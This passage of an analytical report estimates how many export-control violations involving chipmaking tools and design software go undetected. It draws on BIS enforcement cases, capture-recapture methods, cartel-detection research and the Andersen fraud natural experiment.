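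| Integra | Self-disclosure | 2024, penalty | Unknown |
| TSMC dies in Huawei's processor | Outside laboratory, according to an unnamed source | October 2024, press reports | Unknown |
| AI servers in Singapore | Anonymous tip | March 2025, arrests | Unknown |
| Megaspeed | Commerce's own monitoring, according to officials | By November 2026 | Unknown |
| Seagate | Unknown | October 2021, Senate staff report | Unknown |

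The minimum times for Exyte, GlobalFoundries and Bosch assume that each company stopped the sales once it recognised the problem.

None of the six toolmaker and EDA cases has a documented first lead. A likely one can be inferred from the dates for Cadence, but the other five are unknown. Coastal is a borderline case because it sold SMIC brushes rather than machines, though Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026) treats it as an equipment maker.

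Seven of the eight comparison cases have a stated first lead, probably because someone wanted the public to know it. BIS publicises self-disclosures to encourage more of them. The Departments of Commerce and Justice credited Commerce's monitoring with the Megaspeed lead in a statement meant to correct press reports about the case. Informants usually avoid publicity, and a case that began with a secret tip would appear in the table as "unknown". Self-disclosure's share of four of the seven stated leads therefore doesn't show that it is the most productive route. In its announcement of the Applied Materials settlement, BIS named its own export enforcement office as the investigator, which leaves open who alerted that office.

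### Why the known cases are a skewed sample

People find different violations depending on what they examine. A company reports the sales it has recognised as illegal, a chip analyst examines finished products, and a customs officer checks a crate against its paperwork. None of them is likely to learn that a Chinese dealer has sold a used etcher to a factory in the same city that is barred from receiving it.

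A made-up example shows how far this can distort the record. Suppose large vendors commit 20 of 100 violations and small dealers commit the other 80. Investigators learn of half the vendors' violations, because vendors keep records and answer subpoenas, but only one in 20 of the dealers'. The known cases would then be ten by vendors and four by dealers. Anyone who took them as typical would attribute 71 percent of violations to vendors, when the true share is 20 percent.

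The real list has a similar problem with customers. According to Kharon, almost every case in the burst of penalties BIS imposed in early 2026 involved SMIC. SMIC is China's leading contract chipmaker and may well receive more illegal equipment than anyone else. But BIS has also watched it closely since 2020, and an investigation of one SMIC supplier can lead officials to others. A less prominent factory on the Entity List could receive a lot of illegal equipment without appearing in any case.

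Researchers have a fuller record of corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all the reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, the media and industry regulators played important parts in detection, which did not depend on the obvious watchdogs, such as investors, auditors and the SEC. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a reward. Employees at toolmakers have that access, but they have no prospect of a reward for reporting most export violations. Because the study covers only reported frauds, it can't show how many went undetected.

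### Counting the overlap between routes

Biologists can estimate how many animals live in a forest without seeing all of them. Suppose they trap six animals, mark and release them, and later trap five. If three of the five are marked, the first catch probably contained about three-fifths of the population, so the estimated population is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10.

Two routes to detection could replace the two catches. Suppose insiders report six violations and trade analysts find five, three of which insiders also reported. Together they know of eight violations, and the estimated total is ten, so two remain undetected. The next table shows how that estimate changes with the overlap.

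| Violations found by both routes | Known violations | Estimated total | Estimated hidden violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 0 | 11 | No estimate | No estimate |

With so few cases, a single coincidence can triple the hidden number.

The calculation also assumes that the routes are independent, and routes to export violations often aren't. Suppose investigators found the six violations and reporters found the five, but reporters learned of two of the three shared cases from people who knew about the investigations, as apparently happened with Applied Materials. Reporters didn't find those two independently. Without them, reporters have three cases, one of which investigators also found, and the estimate rises from 10 to 6 × 3 / 1 = 18.

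Two routes can also overlap too little, which would make the estimate too high. Chip analysts examine products and customs officers inspect freight, so they may rarely find the same violation even if few remain hidden. Violations that neither group could ever notice, such as illegal software downloads, make the estimate too low.

BIS's disclosure rules create an extreme form of this problem. A company gets credit only if it tells BIS before another lead has started an inquiry, so no case can be on both the list of credited disclosures and the list of cases the government was already investigating. The rules therefore make the overlap zero, however many violations remain hidden. For the toolmaker and EDA cases, an outsider can't even draw up the lists, because the first leads are unknown.

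Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, adapted the method to work with only one authority. He studied companies that the European Commission caught in cartels, secret agreements to fix prices or share markets, and treated each year of enforcement as a new round of trapping. His data covered 110 cases and 492 companies up to 2005. The 94 companies that the Commission caught more than once mattered most.

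Each company has a record of ones and zeros. A company caught in year one, missed in year two, caught in year three and missed in year four has the record 1, 0, 1, 0. Let φ be the chance that a company remains catchable for another year, and p the chance that the Commission catches it in a given year. If both stay constant, the probability of that record after the first capture is:

φ(1 − p) × φp × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − p)]

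In year two the company stays catchable but escapes. In year three it stays catchable and the Commission catches it. In year four it either drops out, perhaps because it has stopped colluding, or stays catchable and escapes again. Ormosi looked for the values of p and φ that made the actual records most likely. In the version of the model that fitted best, p varied from year to year and φ was different in the year after a capture.

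Ormosi estimated that the Commission's yearly chance of catching a company was below 20 percent in all but three years, and often below 10 percent. Only about 29 percent of companies remained catchable through the year after they were caught. After that, 88 percent remained catchable from each year to the next. Some of the others may have stopped breaking the rules and some may have learned to hide better, but the method can't distinguish between the two. He regards his detection rates as upper limits, because companies that the Commission never caught are presumably at least as hard to catch as those it did. He later expanded the data to 588 companies and extended them to 2009.

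The method requires repeat offenders, and no company appears twice in the table of export cases. If BIS penalises a toolmaker once and never again, the toolmaker may have started obeying the law or BIS may be missing its later violations, and the record would look the same either way.

A penalty also changes the chance that a company will be caught again. Under its settlement, Applied Materials must audit its equipment exports to and within China for 2026 and 2027 and give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the results, including any potential violations. If it fails to complete the audits, BIS can bar it from exporting for three years, according to the agency's order. A second case against Applied would therefore be a poor guide to how likely other toolmakers are to be caught.

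### How many violations last five years unseen?

If investigators have a 15 percent chance of discovering a violation in any given year, 85 percent of violations remain undetected after one year and 44 percent (0.85⁵) after five. The five-year share would be 77 percent if the yearly chance were 5 percent, and 17 percent if it were 30 percent.

The government normally has five years to bring charges. If each violation had a 15 percent chance of being discovered each year, 44 percent would become too old to punish before anyone noticed them. The real figure would be higher, since investigators need time to build a case. If they needed two years, they would have to discover a violation within three years, and 61 percent would go unpunished.

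The time limit is less strict for a company that wants to settle, because the company can agree to pause or waive it. BIS's settlement with Cadence covered sales from September 2015, which were more than five years old when the first known subpoena arrived. A dealer in China with no American business has little reason to make such an agreement.

The 15 percent figure comes from research on cartels. In *Price Fixing*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) used the length of the conspiracies in a large sample of Justice Department cases to estimate that the authorities had at most a 13 to 17 percent chance of charging a price-fixing conspiracy in a given year. Many people who later used the figure misunderstood it, often dropping the words "at most".

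A cartel can end because the authorities discover it or because its members fall out, and how long it lasted does not by itself show which happened. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, therefore argue that the 15 percent is the yearly chance that a cartel ends for either reason, not the chance of discovery alone. They add that one of them had also confused the two in earlier work.

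Each row in the table below fits the same evidence, an 85 percent chance that a cartel survives the year. The last column comes from Harrington and Wei's formula, assuming a cartel that has just collapsed is as easy to discover as an active one.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Yearly chance of discovery | Share of cartels never discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 30% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 63% |
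| 14% | 1.2% | 92% |

Data on how long known cartels lasted are therefore compatible with almost any number of unknown ones.

Illegal exports can also end without government action, as Cadence's main sales did. One important difference from cartels is that an illegally exported machine may run for many years and leaves invoices and service records, so investigators can still find the violation long after the sales have stopped.

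The export cases don't give a reliable detection rate. The times to detection for Cadence and Applied average about three and a half years. In Harrington and Wei's simplest model, the yearly chance of a violation ending is one divided by the average duration, which gives 29 percent. But this figure is based on only two cases, both of which the government caught, and both times to detection are upper limits.

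Known cases can make the average duration of violations look too short, because violations that are easy to discover come to light sooner and more often. They can also make it look too long, because violations that end quickly on their own often go unnoticed. In Harrington and Wei's simulations of cartels, the resulting error was usually below 20 percent, but it reached about 34 percent when cartels differed widely in how likely they were to collapse.

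If some violations are much harder to discover than others, more will also go undetected than the average chance of discovery suggests. If every violation had a 15 percent chance of discovery each year, 44 percent would remain undetected after five years. If half had a 30 percent chance and the other half had none, the average would still start at 15 percent, but 58 percent would remain undetected. The second case may be closer to the truth for chipmaking tools, if investigators can find violations in a vendor's files but have almost no way of finding a resale between two Chinese companies.

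Slow detection also means the list of known cases is out of date. The wider American restrictions on chipmaking tools began in October 2022, and all the conduct charged in the Cadence and Applied cases came earlier. If each violation had a 15 percent chance of being detected each year, about half of those from October 2022 would still be undetected in late 2026, and investigators would still be working on many of the rest. So the lack of a known case against a major toolmaker over those restrictions is weak evidence that toolmakers have obeyed them.

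### What a burst of scrutiny revealed about fraud

In late 2001 an accounting scandal broke at the energy company Enron and soon brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large American listed companies had used Andersen and now needed a new auditor. The new auditors had good reason to look for hidden problems, as did journalists and the traders who profit when a share price falls.

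Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated this as a natural experiment, an event that happens to put one of two similar groups under different conditions. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million, and counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.

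The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients were no more or less likely to commit fraud than other companies before the scandal, and that the extra scrutiny afterwards exposed every fraud among them. If fraud then came to light at 6 percent of Andersen's former clients and 2 percent of the other companies, the normal detection rate would be 2 / 6, or one in three.

| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share normally detected |
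|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Accounts corrected for more than clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud in general | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting cases pursued by the SEC | 59 | 52% |

The assumption that all misconduct at Andersen's former clients was exposed is most plausible for the top two rows, because auditors are best placed to notice those types. Pooling those rows gives the study's preferred estimate of 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. If some frauds at those clients stayed hidden, the true share is lower.

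The evidence for the other assumption is fairly good. From 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients were not significantly more prone to misconduct than other companies on any of eight measures. From 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded, the two groups again had similar detection rates. But Dyck and colleagues use "fraud" loosely, since their data consist largely of settled allegations and corrected accounts, and nobody proved intent in court.

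In similar research on cartels, Davies and Ormosi estimate that undetected harm is at least twice as large as detected harm, which would mean that authorities find at most a third of the harm that occurs. They also estimate that detected harm is at most a sixth of the harm cartels would do if the law deterred nobody. Measuring harm rather than counting cases would make sense for export controls too, since one sale of a critical machine can matter more than dozens of sales of brushes.

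Researchers would need an event that exposed some toolmakers to intense scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct to repeat the Andersen experiment with chip exports. Something similar happened at Cadence in 2020, when the new rule on military users led to the customer checks that exposed the alias. The same rule applied to Synopsys and Siemens, and it would be useful to know what they found.

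Even full answers from every company would provide very little data, because there are five leading toolmakers and three main EDA vendors. Dyck and colleagues studied 2,757 companies and still found only 21 frauds exposed by auditors. The House committee's request for sales data is no substitute, because it went to all five toolmakers, which left none for comparison, and the committee wasn't looking for violations.

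It would also be wrong to use the one-third figure to multiply the known export cases by three. Auditors, investors and lawyers can earn money by finding fraud in a listed company's accounts, but nobody has a comparable reason to search for an illegal shipment of an ion implanter, which suggests a lower detection rate for exports. On the other hand, a toolmaker's direct sale leaves a multi-tonne machine in a known factory and may leave an export filing in a government database, so a determined investigator has more evidence to work with. The research is a good reason to expect undetected violations, but it can't be used to estimate how many there are.

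### Foreign tools in barred factories

Factories on the Entity List would contain foreign machines even if every supplier had obeyed the law, so the many foreign machines in them are not direct evidence of undetected leakage.

Many of the machines arrived before the restrictions. The 180 tools that SMIC bought from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020 all went into its Chinese factories, and many are still running, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Applied later shipped 54 implanters illegally. An inspector picking at random from those 234 machines would choose an illegally shipped one less than a quarter of the time. The chance would presumably be lower at most other factories, because SMIC is the customer in the largest known violation by a toolmaker.

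Licensed sales lower the odds further. Applied requested hundreds of licences to ship items to SMIC from the time of SMIC's listing through 2023. BIS's order does not give the number granted, but in the House committee's figures for two unnamed toolmakers, more than half of the licence applications for SMIC and its affiliates succeeded.

Machines can also go lawfully to SMIC affiliates that aren't on the list, sometimes in a building next door to a listed one.

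An observer can rule out some of these explanations. A machine's serial number would show when it was built, and therefore whether it could predate the restrictions. Its exact location would show whether it is in a building that belongs to a listed company. But licence records are confidential, so an outsider with both details still couldn't establish a violation. Even BIS might need the toolmaker's help, because a licence might cover the original delivery but not a later move.

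Parts are harder to explain and trace. If a factory can't get a licence to replace a worn part in a lawful old machine, but the machine keeps running, the factory has got a replacement some other way. It could be a Chinese copy, a part from another machine, a spare from before the restrictions or an illegal import.

### Large leakage or large legal gaps?

Some analysts believe a great deal of controlled technology reaches China undetected. IAPS describes BIS and industry as "largely in the dark" about when diversion happens, who is responsible and how widespread it is. Its strongest evidence concerns chips. It thinks smugglers probably took hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips, worth billions of dollars, into China, and it cites the TSMC dies that reached Huawei.

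Chip smuggling is a poor guide to how often chipmaking tools leak, although authorities that could miss chip smuggling on that scale could also miss a few dozen machines. A smuggler can carry AI chips in a suitcase, and any data centre with suitable servers can use them. A chipmaking tool may fill a room, and a factory usually needs the manufacturer's engineers to install and maintain it. Whole machines therefore probably leak undetected much less often than chips do, but small parts and design software are about as easy to move as chips.

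The opposing view is that China gets most of what it needs legally, from suppliers outside the United States and through BIS-licensed sales. The House committee's proposals for wider restrictions fit that view.

Undetected illegal sales would have to be very large to rival the open trade. Applied's charges covered equipment worth $126 million. If that was only a twentieth of all illegal tool sales in the same period, a far lower detection rate than Dyck and colleagues found for fraud, the total would be about $2.5 billion. That is less than 7 percent of the $38 billion that Chinese customers spent with the five leading toolmakers in 2024 alone. This is a rough test, because it scales up from one case and the committee did not check that every sale in its $38 billion total was lawful.

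The dollar value of a violation is an imperfect measure of its importance. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, SMIC's leaders urged Applied to hurry because the implanters were "the bottle neck" for expanding one of SMIC's Beijing subsidiaries. A few million dollars' worth of missing equipment can hold up a factory that costs billions. Even a small illegal shipment of a part or machine that no other country will sell could matter more than a large volume of ordinary trade.

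The damage from a violation depends largely on whether the buyer could have found a lawful substitute. If Applied was right that foreign competitors could soon have supplied the implanters, its violations sped up SMIC's expansion by some months and kept the revenue in an American company, but SMIC would have expanded without them. If the competitors would have taken years, the violations did much more damage. BIS did not need to settle that question to impose a penalty, and did not settle it in its order.

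The two sides also disagree partly about how to label the same shipments. Applied thought it had found a legal gap when it moved the final assembly of its implanters to South Korea. An analyst who accepted that reasoning would have counted all 54 machines as lawful sales, but after BIS's ruling they count as leakage.
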